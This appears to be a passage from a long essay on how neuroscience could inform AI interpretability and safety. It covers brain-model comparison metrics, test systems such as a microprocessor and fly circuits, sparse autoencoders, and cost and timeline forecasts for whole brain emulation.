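CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

XᵀY has one entry for each pairing of a neuron and a unit. To compute the entry, the neuron's response to each picture is multiplied by the unit's response to the same picture, and the products are added up. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

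Suppose a brain has one neuron and a model has two units.

| Picture | Neuron | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black dog | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| White dog | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Black car | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| White car | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The neuron and unit A distinguish dogs from cars, while unit B distinguishes black from white. Multiplying the neuron's column by A's gives 4, and by B's gives 0, so the numerator is 4² + 0² = 16. In the denominator, the neuron contributes 4 and the model contributes √(4² + 4²), or about 5.66. The CKA is therefore 16 ÷ (4 × 5.66), or about 0.71.

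Linear prediction gives a different result. The model predicts the neuron perfectly, because unit B can be given a weight of zero. In the other direction, the neuron predicts unit A perfectly and unit B not at all, for an average of 50%.

### How different systems get the same score

Höfling and colleagues compared 47 vision models with fMRI scans of ten people watching three-second video clips. Models with quite different designs and training scored about the same in most visual areas. On linear prediction, the best models predicted a person's brain responses at least as well as another person's brain responses did. That is roughly the standard suggested in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025), that models should resemble brains as closely as brains resemble one another.

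The team then ran a stricter test, comparing one person's activity in a visual area, such as V1, with another person's activity in every visual area. This gave each area a profile of strong and weak matches, which was much the same from person to person. A model layer that works like V1 should have V1's profile. No model reproduced the profiles as well as other people's brains did. V-JEPA 2, a family of video models with the highest ordinary scores, did badly for most areas. Under linear prediction, its layers matched V1 and much later areas about equally well, whereas one person's V1 matches another person's V1 better than it matches those later areas.

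In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT2-XL, an early language model, accounted for all the explainable variance in one set of brain recordings. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) found that sentences from the same passage could appear in both the training set and the test set of that study. This is a flaw because brain activity changes slowly, so responses to neighbouring sentences look alike whatever the sentences mean.

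To show how much this mattered, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contained no language and gave similar numbers to sentences that were close together in time. On all three datasets, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better. When the team kept whole passages, sentences or stories out of the training set, the simple model's score dropped to zero, while GPT2-XL's fell but stayed well above zero. In two of the three datasets, this change also largely reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers by how brain-like they seemed, so anyone using the original scores to locate language processing in the model would have picked the wrong layers. Hadidi and colleagues add that many studies in the field avoid these mistakes.

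A poor measure can also make similar systems look different. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one network from different random starting points. Linear prediction between the copies was only moderately accurate in the middle layers. But corresponding layers were very similar until their last step, where each unit passes its total input through a nonlinear function, much as a neuron turns its inputs into a firing rate. When the team reversed that step before comparing the copies, the match improved greatly and different layers became easier to tell apart.

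Thobani and colleagues conclude that researchers should find the strictest type of mapping that still works from one animal's brain to another's, then use it to map models to brains and brains to models. Another remedy is to choose stimuli for which rival models make conflicting predictions, as recommended in a 2026 review by Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, summarised in Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026). Two models that make the same predictions for ordinary photographs may make different ones for an image designed to separate them, and a brain recording can then show which model is wrong.

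### Predicting the model from the brain

In March 2026, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Toronto published a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that tested how well a monkey's neurons predict a model's units, the reverse of the usual comparison. They called the score reverse predictivity.

York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the study used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and planes, against natural backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and artistic variations. The recordings came from IT, the object-recognition area used in some of the robustness studies. An earlier conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), reports that they were made at 288 sites in two macaques, which had to tell the objects apart in pairs (45 in all).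 Eighty people provided data on human performance.

The preprint *Reverse Predictivity* reports that good models explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses. But the same models often contained units that the neurons' responses could not predict, like unit B in the example above. The mismatch appeared in several types of network, including the early image classifier AlexNet and the more recent vision transformer.

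Muzellec and Kar found no such asymmetry when they used each monkey's neurons to predict the other's. This makes it less likely that the asymmetry arose because a few hundred recording sites are too few to predict anything well. The unpredictable units might still have counterparts elsewhere in the brain. For example, a unit that responds to colour or fine texture might match neurons in an earlier visual area.

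Muzellec and Kar compared the tenth of units that IT neurons predicted best with the tenth they predicted worst. The best-predicted units more accurately predicted how well both people and monkeys distinguished the objects. This suggests that these units have more to do with how primates recognise things. The result could also arise because IT neurons carry a lot of information about object identity. The units they predict well probably do too, and such units would help to predict performance on any object task.

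The main lesson for interpretability is that a model's match with the brain may come from only some of its units. Explaining those units leaves the rest unexplained, and the rest can still affect the model's output. The preprint lists adversarial robustness among the factors that influence reverse predictivity, so it would be worth testing whether attacks on a model work mainly through units with no counterpart in the brain.

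Models can get better at predicting neurons, the usual measure, while becoming harder to predict from neurons. Muzellec explains in *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar* that this happened with larger models and with models trained to do one task very well. Training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks improved both scores. The match may also depend on what the monkey is doing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 models with recordings made while monkeys either passively viewed images or identified the objects in them. The models matched the brain less well when the monkeys had a task.

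In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) tried to reduce the asymmetry without training on neural data. They trained image models with an extra penalty that concentrated the variance of each model's activity in fewer patterns. If the patterns are ranked by how much variance they carry, the variance of the pattern at rank i falls roughly as i^(−α), and the penalty pushed α upwards. The tenth pattern carries a tenth as much variance as the first when α is 1, and about a thirtieth as much when α is 1.5.

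Reverse prediction rose from 12% to 29%. The team combined the forward score F and the reverse score R into one number,

combined score = 2FR ÷ (F + R),

which rose from about 20% to 31%. Working backwards through the formula, forward prediction must have fallen from around 60% to around 33%. That is a large loss, although the paper describes the reductions as "modest".

Making the model represent less is also an easy way to raise the reverse score. In the earlier example, deleting unit B would raise reverse prediction from 50% to 100%, but the model would no longer distinguish black from white. Kostousov and colleagues found that activity in their models became concentrated in fewer dimensions as α rose. This change may bring a model closer to the brain, or it may just leave less in the model to predict.

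### A microprocessor as a test animal

Similarity scores don't show whether anyone has explained either system. To test whether a method can explain a system, researchers need one whose workings they already know. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, as a model organism. Hobbyists had already photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its wiring, which allowed an exact simulation of all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

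Jonas and Kording had better data on the chip than any neuroscientist has on a brain. They knew every connection, could record the state of every transistor, and could remove any transistor without disturbing the others. They also knew what a good explanation of the chip looks like, because engineering students learn one. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and carries it out using circuits such as adders and registers (small stores for numbers).

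An analysis of the chip's wiring diagram sorted its transistors into several apparent types. Some of these groups corresponded to real functions, such as storing a value. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups explained little about how it runs a program.

Removing transistors one at a time was more misleading. For 1,565 transistors, removing any one left all three games able to start, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three from starting. Each of the remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. From similar results in an animal, a neuroscientist might conclude that some cells were dedicated to one behavior, as if some transistors were dedicated to Donkey Kong. In fact, these transistors belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, which one game needs at start-up and another doesn't. Some transistors also seemed to be tuned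 to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although none was designed to represent brightness.

Interpretability researchers do much the same when they ablate a unit in an AI model. The chip example shows that a correct causal finding ("without this part, that behaviour fails") can suggest a false explanation ("this part is for that behaviour"). Jonas and Kording say they might have learned more from lesions if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one kind of sum, instead of running a whole game.

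The study doesn't show that the same methods fail on brains or AI models. Engineers designed the chip with hardly any spare parts, so removing one transistor often stops the whole chip from working. Brains and trained networks spread their work over many units and usually keep working when a few units are lost. Most of the study's analyses were also general-purpose and didn't start from a theory of how the chip works, whereas researchers studying the best-understood brain circuits began with a theory and designed experiments that could have refuted it.

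### Two fly circuits with known explanations

One such circuit keeps track of which way a fly is facing. In the 1990s, theorists trying to explain the sense of direction in rats proposed a ring of neurons, each standing for one heading. Neighbours on the ring excite one another, and neurons further apart inhibit one another, so only one bump of activity can persist. When the animal turns, other neurons move the bump around the ring.

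In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman at Janelia found such a bump in the centre of a fly's brain. It moved around a ring-shaped structure as the fly turned, even in the dark. Two years later, Jayaraman's group used light to create a bump somewhere else on the ring, and the original one disappeared, as the theory predicts. Other experiments identified neurons whose fibres return to the ring one step to the side of where they started, and activating these neurons moved the bump. Connectomes later confirmed the sideways wiring and helped identify the neurons that supply the inhibition.

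A linear decoder can read the fly's heading from the ring, but it would work equally well if the ring only received the heading from elsewhere. An interpretability method that recovers the mechanism should also find that the ring holds the bump of activity in place by itself, and identify the neurons that move it. Researchers can check both findings against the wiring and against what happens when they activate the neurons.

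The fly's motion detectors are a harder test. In 1956, Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed that insects detect motion by comparing the signals from two neighbouring points in the visual field after delaying one of them. The two signals arrive together and reinforce each other if a bright edge passes the point with the delayed signal first, but arrive at different times if the edge moves the other way.

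T4 neurons make a comparison of this kind, but researchers needed several attempts to work out how. In 2013, a partial connectome suggested that T4 compares signals from two types of neuron, Mi1 and Tm3. A more complete map in 2017 showed further inputs, including Mi4 and Mi9, which connect on opposite sides of the T4 cell. In 2022, Lukas Groschner and colleagues reported that T4 effectively multiplies two signals, because excitation arrives just as Mi9 stops inhibiting the cell. When they reduced levels of the receptor that this inhibition depends on, T4 neurons became less selective for direction.

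The 1956 theory was right in outline, but the first account based on wiring had the wrong details. Researchers can now test whether a new method would have avoided that error. Some of the simulated fly networks described above had the correct wiring and detected motion well, but the neurons that detect upward motion in the fly responded most strongly to downward motion in the simulation. Even a perfect explanation of those networks would therefore have been wrong about the fly.

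Both circuits are small, orderly and largely innate, so they may be much easier to explain than anything a language model learns. Their explanations are also already published, so a researcher could adjust a method, even unintentionally, until it found the ring. A fairer test would be to apply the method to an unexplained circuit, publish its predictions, and then check them by silencing the neurons it identifies.

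### Mixed neurons and sparse features

Neuroscientists and AI researchers have both found neurons that don't fit the idea that each neuron does one job. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues showed that many neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex respond to combinations, such as a particular picture during a particular task. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* argues that even a neuron in the visual areas, which textbooks treat as a detector of a single pattern, can signal two features by firing more for one and less for the other.

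AI researchers have a related idea, superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent dogs, cars and trees. The network can assign each concept a direction:

- dog = (1, 0)
- car = (−0.5, 0.87)
- tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

We can detect a concept by multiplying each neuron's activity by the matching entry in the concept's direction and adding the results. A picture of a dog scores 1 for dog and −0.5 each for car and tree. A picture of a dog and a car scores 0.5 for each and −1 for tree. If all three appear, the patterns cancel out and the neurons' activity is zero. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to both brains and AI models.

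A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate concepts. It is a small network that converts recorded activity into a longer list of features, most of them at zero, and then rebuilds the original activity from that list. Training reduces

loss = reconstruction error + λ × total feature activity,

where λ determines how strongly the network has to economise on features. In the example, a successful autoencoder would turn the activity of two neurons into three features, one each for dogs, cars and trees.

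Sparse coding was originally a theory about brains. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a program trained to describe photographs using few active features at a time learned edge detectors like those in the primary visual cortex (V1). AI researchers later used the same principle to search language models for interpretable features, and neuroscientists have since adopted the AI researchers' versions of the method.

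Researchers have looked for sparse features both in neural recordings and in models trained on them. NLDisco, a software package from 2025, searches the recordings directly. *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* reports that it recovered the correct features from artificial data in which they were known. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to a transformer trained on activity from mouse visual cortex. Features found this way explain the transformer, which may not process images as the mouse does.

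A third approach uses features from a language model. Lepori (2026) and two co-authors used such features to predict fMRI scans of eight people listening to speech. They included a separate measure of how surprising each word was, so that effects of surprise would not be attributed to the features. This separation matters because, as *Disentangling Superpositions* explains, ordinary models of brain responses can make identical predictions from different mixtures of meanings, in which case researchers cannot tell which meaning a voxel responds to.

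Sparse methods such as autoencoders always return a list of features, and people can usually think of a label for each one, so a list of labelled features doesn't show that the method found real components. The Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability* describes using a sparse method on neurons that respond to whisker movements and smells, and raises the question of whether components found this way are "really the ground-truth". Success on artificial data doesn't answer this question, because the designers usually build in the sparse structure that the method assumes.

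Brain recordings pose a further difficulty because they are usually incomplete. An autoencoder trained on a language model receives every activation in a layer, while one trained on mouse recordings may receive the activity of only a few hundred neurons out of millions. If a concept is spread over neurons that nobody recorded, the autoencoder may miss it or merge it with another. However, animal experiments can test what a feature represents without relying on anyone's labels. If a feature supposedly represents a looming shadow, experimenters can use light to activate the neurons that contribute most to it and see whether the animal flees.

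Researchers have borrowed theories from neuroscience as well as methods. Global workspace theory, proposed by Bernard Baars in 1988, holds that most of the brain's specialised processes work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" with limited capacity, which makes it available to all of them. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues tested the idea in language models. These models suit the question because researchers can look for a small set of activations that many other components use, then overwrite it. If the theory's account of information flow applies, overwriting the set should affect many unrelated tasks at once. Safety researchers would then know where to monitor a model, but the result would not show that the model is conscious.

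### Whether AI models are the better test bed

One objection to all this work on brains is that interpretability methods are meant for AI models, which are also much easier to observe and intervene on than flies. Researchers can even build models with known workings. In 2023, a group at DeepMind released Tracr, a program that converts simple, human-written algorithms into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then check whether an interpretability method finds the algorithm in that transformer.

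Some neuroscientists want to use AI models in the same way. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) treats the models as systems to perturb and modify to learn about brains, although nobody built them for that purpose. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that the two fields are exchanging approaches. Many neuroscientists now aim to predict neural activity, while AI safety researchers study circuits by intervening on them. The article warns that prediction can't replace an explanation of the mechanism.

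Researchers develop interpretability methods on transformers and usually test them there too, so a method may rely on some quirk of that design. Networks made by Tracr are much tidier than trained ones, so success on them may say little about whether a method works on a large language model. Nobody designed the fly's brain to be readable, and it works very differently from a transformer. If a method recovers the right mechanism in both, it's more likely to work on future AI systems whose designs we don't yet know.

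This reply has some merit, but it doesn't justify starting with brains. If a method fails on a fly, the cause could be the method itself, the slow and noisy recordings, or signals such as neuropeptides that the wiring diagram doesn't show. A failure on a network whose workings are known can only come from the method. It makes sense to run this cheaper test first and then test only the methods that pass it on the fly brain.

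If an interpretability method fails on recordings from a fly's brain, researchers can use an AI model to help work out why. They could take a network whose mechanism they know, hide most of its units, blur the timing of the rest and add noise until the data are about as poor as the fly recordings. If the method still found the network's mechanism but missed the ring in the fly's brain, poor recordings would be a less likely explanation. The failure would then point to a weakness in the method that tests on AI models had not revealed.

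## Forecasts of cost and time, and whole brain emulation

Researchers with a complete emulation of a brain could read and overwrite every simulated neuron, as they already do with the units of an AI model, instead of depending on sparse, noisy recordings. Some people also hope that an emulated person would be safer than any advanced AI that engineers design from scratch. Even if they are right, this will matter little if other kinds of advanced AI arrive decades earlier.

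### What counts as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation. Given the same inputs and starting conditions, a simulation produces the same outputs as the original system, but may produce them in a different way. An emulation produces them by reproducing the original's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The language model trained on a person's diary, described earlier, is a simulation.

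The difference matters most in unfamiliar situations. A simulation can match a person's behaviour in every test and still behave differently in a situation the tests left out, because nothing inside it makes it react as the person would. A good emulation should react as the person would because its behaviour has the same internal causes.

The phrase "a chosen level" leaves room for disagreement, for example about whether a model can treat each neuron as a single unit that adds up its inputs or must include its ion channels. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore grade models on seven scales: accuracy of the wiring, share of neurons included, variety of cell types, plasticity (how connections change with experience), detail within each neuron, neuromodulation and time resolution. They set a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation, and call it "whole brain" only if it includes at least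 90% of the neurons. A model could meet both standards and still make poor predictions about the real animal.

Schons, the project lead of that report, gives a shorter list of requirements in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*: a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulators such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No current model has all of these. For example, the fly simulations described earlier use real wiring but can't learn.

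In the largest attempt so far, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, about as many as a human brain has. They used 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run most AI models. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, taking ten hours to cover about five minutes of brain time. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Computers can handle a network of roughly this size, but researchers can learn little from the model about any actual brain because most of its connections are guesses.

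### Would a copied mind be safer?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers three possible advantages of reaching advanced AI through emulation, though he has reservations about each. People might understand an emulation better than other AI, it might have human motives, and the "takeoff" from human-level to far greater ability might be slower.

People have long experience of one another's strengths and weaknesses, and an emulated person would also understand people. Mineault and colleagues add that we could apply existing moral frameworks to emulated minds, and that if an emulation failed, it might fail in human-like ways. But our experience is with people who have one body and need sleep. An emulation could run faster than a person or exist in thousands of copies, and its developers would probably want to make it cleverer. Bostrom points out that knowing what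 a mind can do now doesn't tell us how it would respond to such changes.

One argument for whole brain emulation is that a faithful copy of a kind person would start out kind, so developers wouldn't have to write down human values. The copy would have to be very accurate. Alcohol impairs a person's judgement without rewiring their brain, so modest errors in an emulation's chemistry could also greatly change its judgement.

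*Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) summarises a talk in which Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford used evolutionary theory to argue that emulations should begin with human values, but that natural selection could then change them. For instance, if emulations could copy themselves, those most eager to do so would become the most numerous. Avramidou thinks people could shape the emulations' environment to encourage better outcomes.

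The takeoff might be slower because emulation needs so much hardware. Schons estimates that even with the simplest neuron models, one human brain would require about 20,000 GPUs, so only a few emulations could run at first. But engineers would soon look for parts of the brain they could simplify or leave out, and emulated engineers could help them. Someone could also build another kind of AI later, and Bostrom warns that the world would then go through two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and then to AI.

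### Extrapolating the growth of recordings

To build an emulation, researchers need recordings of neural activity as well as a wiring diagram. The number of neurons they can record at once has doubled about every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. If growth continued at those rates, the wait to reach a given target would be

years = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current number).

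For the 70 million neurons of a mouse, starting from 5,000 with electrodes and a million with imaging, this gives

- electrodes: 5.2 × log₂(14,000) ≈ 72 years
- imaging: 1.6 × log₂(70) ≈ 10 years.

For the 86 billion neurons of a human, the same sums give 125 and 26 years.

Rougher figures from Zanichelli and colleagues give similar results. They report that since 2008, the number of neurons recorded has grown from a few hundred to several thousand with electrodes, and from a few thousand to about a million with calcium imaging. If "a few hundred" means 300, "several thousand" 5,000 and "a few thousand" 3,000, the number doubles about every 4.2 years with electrodes and every 2 years with calcium imaging. At those rates, electrodes would reach every neuron in a mouse brain in 58 years, and calcium imaging in 12.

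Neuron counts overstate how close imaging is to recording what an emulation would need, because the microscopes that film a million neurons are slow. Schons puts their speed at about 20 images a second, or 20 million readings a second in total. He assumes that an emulation would need 200 readings a second from each neuron, which for a mouse comes to 14 billion a second, or 700 times as many. By his estimate, data rates have grown about 1,000-fold in 40 years, and at that pace the remaining 700-fold increase would take 38 years. However, his figures for the 1980s (five cells, 200 times a second) imply a 20,000-fold increase, which would reduce the remaining time to about 26 years.

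All these extrapolations assume that the next neurons will be as easy to reach as the last ones, but the million neurons filmed so far lie near the surface of the brain. The share of laser light that travels straight to its target falls exponentially with depth:

unscattered share = e^(−depth ÷ scattering length).

If the scattering length is 0.2 millimetres, about 0.7% of the light reaches a depth of 1 millimetre unscattered. At 5 millimetres, still inside a mouse's brain, the share is about one part in 70 billion. A stronger laser can make up for some of the loss, but it also heats the tissue.

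Electrodes can reach deep neurons, but two of the newest probes together record about 1,139 neurons. At that rate, recording a whole mouse brain would take roughly 123,000 probes in a volume of less than half a cubic centimetre.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future. Mapping the wiring avoids this problem because researchers can take as long as they need to image preserved tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend using small animals to learn how wiring and molecules determine a neuron's activity, then applying those rules to maps of larger brains. Schons calls this approach speculative but surprisingly underexplored. Its main weakness is that rules learned from a fish might not hold in human cortex, and researchers would have only sparse human recordings to check them against.

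### Estimates of cost and date

About 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders attended the two-day workshop that Rao describes, in Berkeley in May 2024. Schons based his later estimates on discussions with more than 50 researchers and on technological trends.

| Target | Workshop estimates in Rao | Schons |
|---|---|---|
| Animal with under a million neurons | $2.5–10 million, 2–4 years (low fidelity) | About $100 million, 3–8 years |
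| Mouse | $20 million, 4 years (low fidelity) | About $1 billion, in the 2030s |
| Human | $1–2 billion, 7 years (low fidelity); $2–4 billion, about 10 years (high fidelity) | Tens of billions of dollars, by the late 2040s |

Some of the gap comes from differing definitions. A "low-fidelity" emulation is a model trained on recordings and behaviour that does not reproduce the brain's mechanisms. Under the definitions of Zanichelli and colleagues, such a model is closer to a simulation.

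The workshop's figures are also very rough. Rao calls them ballpark estimates and says the participants didn't all agree on them. One working group thought that a comprehensive low-fidelity model of a human could take up to 20 years, while the summary table gives seven. Many of the participants work on these technologies or fund them, which may have made them optimistic.

Schons gives wide margins of error. The mouse and human emulations could each cost ten times as much as he estimates. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would put the first human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Both estimates assume that someone has already succeeded with a smaller brain.

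That first step looks the most plausible. A single zebrafish dataset combining activity and wiring has cost more than $10 million since 2019, but Schons expects later ones to be much cheaper, so $100 million might pay for many animals. For a human brain, even the cost of the wiring diagram is unclear. Mineault and colleagues think new optical methods could bring it below $1 billion within ten years, but extrapolating from electron microscopy gives $20 trillion or more. The workshop mentioned at the start rated emulation highest for potential impact on AI safety and lowest for feasibility.

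Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. This weakens the safety case considerably, because developers couldn't copy a specific person with a long record of good judgement. The emulation would be a composite with no record of its own.

### Would it arrive in time?

Forecasts for AI are mostly earlier. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI sets a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 as the date for the first general AI system. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later, in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition is demanding, since the AI must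 outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

If OpenAI meets its target, its automated researcher will arrive before the earliest date for an emulated fly or fish, and about 20 years before an emulated human. Human emulation comes first only under the experts' median forecast, by a year or two, and only if none of the delays Schons allows for occur. AI systems could also become dangerous well before they meet the institute's definition.

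Human emulation is therefore unlikely to affect how people manage the arrival of advanced AI unless AI progress slows sharply or governments agree to pause it. If the Metaculus date and Schons's central estimate are both right, such a pause would have to last about 15 years, with companies building no more capable AI systems while research on emulation continued.

Even if whole brain emulation arrived in time, running an emulation would be expensive. If renting a GPU costs $2 an hour, the 20,000 GPUs needed would cost $40,000 for each hour of one person's thinking at normal speed. A highly paid expert might charge a few hundred dollars an hour, so anyone who wants trusted people to oversee AI could hire over a hundred experts for the same money. An emulation would have some advantages, since its operators could pause it, inspect it or run the same conversation twice. Cheaper chips would narrow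 the cost gap, but they would also make other AI cheaper.

Schons began studying emulation mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI. He writes that he is now less certain of that motive, given how fast AI is developing, and puts more weight on medicine and basic science. Emulations of small animals could still arrive early enough to help test interpretability methods, but researchers wouldn't learn much about human values from an emulated fly.

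### Could AI speed up neuroscience?

AI has already made parts of the work much faster, particularly tracing neurons through microscope images. If AI systems can soon do the work of researchers, the forecasts for emulation might be too slow. How much too slow depends on the steps AI can't speed up. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s).

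If software and analysis take up 60% of a ten-year project and AI makes them 100 times faster, the project would take about four years, a speedup of about 2.5 times. Infinitely fast software and analysis would save only about three more weeks.

Schons expects AI to help enormously in places but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Chemicals need time to soak into tissue. Many laboratory skills take years of hands-on practice, and the equipment is expensive. Researchers might also discover that they need hundreds of molecular labels rather than the few they had planned for. Experiments on learning are also slow because tracking how a memory changes over a month takes a month.

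More money would shorten some of these delays. A laboratory with 100 microscopes can finish in one year the work that takes 20 microscopes five years, and AI could help to design and run such a facility. An all-out effort might therefore finish well before Schons's dates. However, an AI system that could do decades of neuroscience in a few years would be the kind of system that emulation was supposed to make safer, so its developers would need some other reason to trust it before giving it the work.

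### Would brain data help capabilities more than safety?

A more general objection applies to nearly all uses of neural data. Most of the clear successes described earlier made AI systems better at tasks such as recognising speech or solving puzzles, and none was shown to make a model more honest.

This objection applies particularly to emulation because a copied mind is useful for safety only when the copy is nearly complete, but a company could use a single discovery about how the cortex learns long before then. Rao lists faster development of unaligned AI among the risks of research on brain-like AI. The workshop's organisers hoped that speeding up emulation would produce aligned software intelligence before unaligned AGI became a serious threat, but on the dates above, the effort would produce partial results before a complete emulation.

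One reply is that neuroscience has contributed little to recent progress in AI. The transformer and the practice of training ever larger models on text came mainly from engineering, so more brain data might hardly affect the pace of AI progress. But if ideas from the brain seldom improve AI systems, they will seldom make those systems safer either, which undermines much of the hoped-for benefit. This objection applies less to projects that don't need to transfer a mechanism from brains to AI, such as using a well-understood fly circuit to test an interpretability method.

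A better reply is that funders should choose projects by who is likely to use the results. Any company that builds cameras or robots could use a detailed model of visual cortex. Few companies would have a commercial use for the circuit that stops a mouse attacking pups. Byrnes's case for data from below the cortex rests on a similar distinction. Funders can't control how others use published data, but they can choose which data to pay for first. Choosing projects this way favours small, targeted studies of social motivation over a complete emulation.

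### Are people a safe model?

The other general objection is that people aren't safe themselves, since they have often used power over others badly. That history is evidence against Rao's claim, made in a summary table, that high-fidelity emulation "solves alignment" because sufficiently faithful copies of humans would be aligned with humans.

Mineault and colleagues doubt that choosing an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, would settle the objection, because the choice raises hard questions about identity and values, and great intelligence doesn't guarantee good conduct. They also note that genetically identical twins can lead very different lives, so a copy that receives different inputs may not turn out like the original.

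Mineault and colleagues answer that researchers can copy selected properties of the brain and leave out the rest. They think this is easiest when researchers understand what a brain system computes and can write a new program that does the same. An engineer could then build robust vision without also building in aggression. An emulation would include the aggression, and removing it would require finding and editing the responsible circuits. Mineault and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods might eventually make such editing possible, but they call the idea speculative. Their answer is therefore a good defence of the more modest uses of neural data but a weak defence of emulation.

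Defenders of emulation can also argue that emulations should be compared with other AI, not with a perfect mind. Human faults are at least familiar, and societies have spent thousands of years developing laws, courts and elections to contain them. But those institutions work partly because people are roughly equal in strength and eventually die. A human dictator needs thousands of others to carry out his orders, and some may refuse, whereas an emulated dictator could fill those posts with copies of himself.
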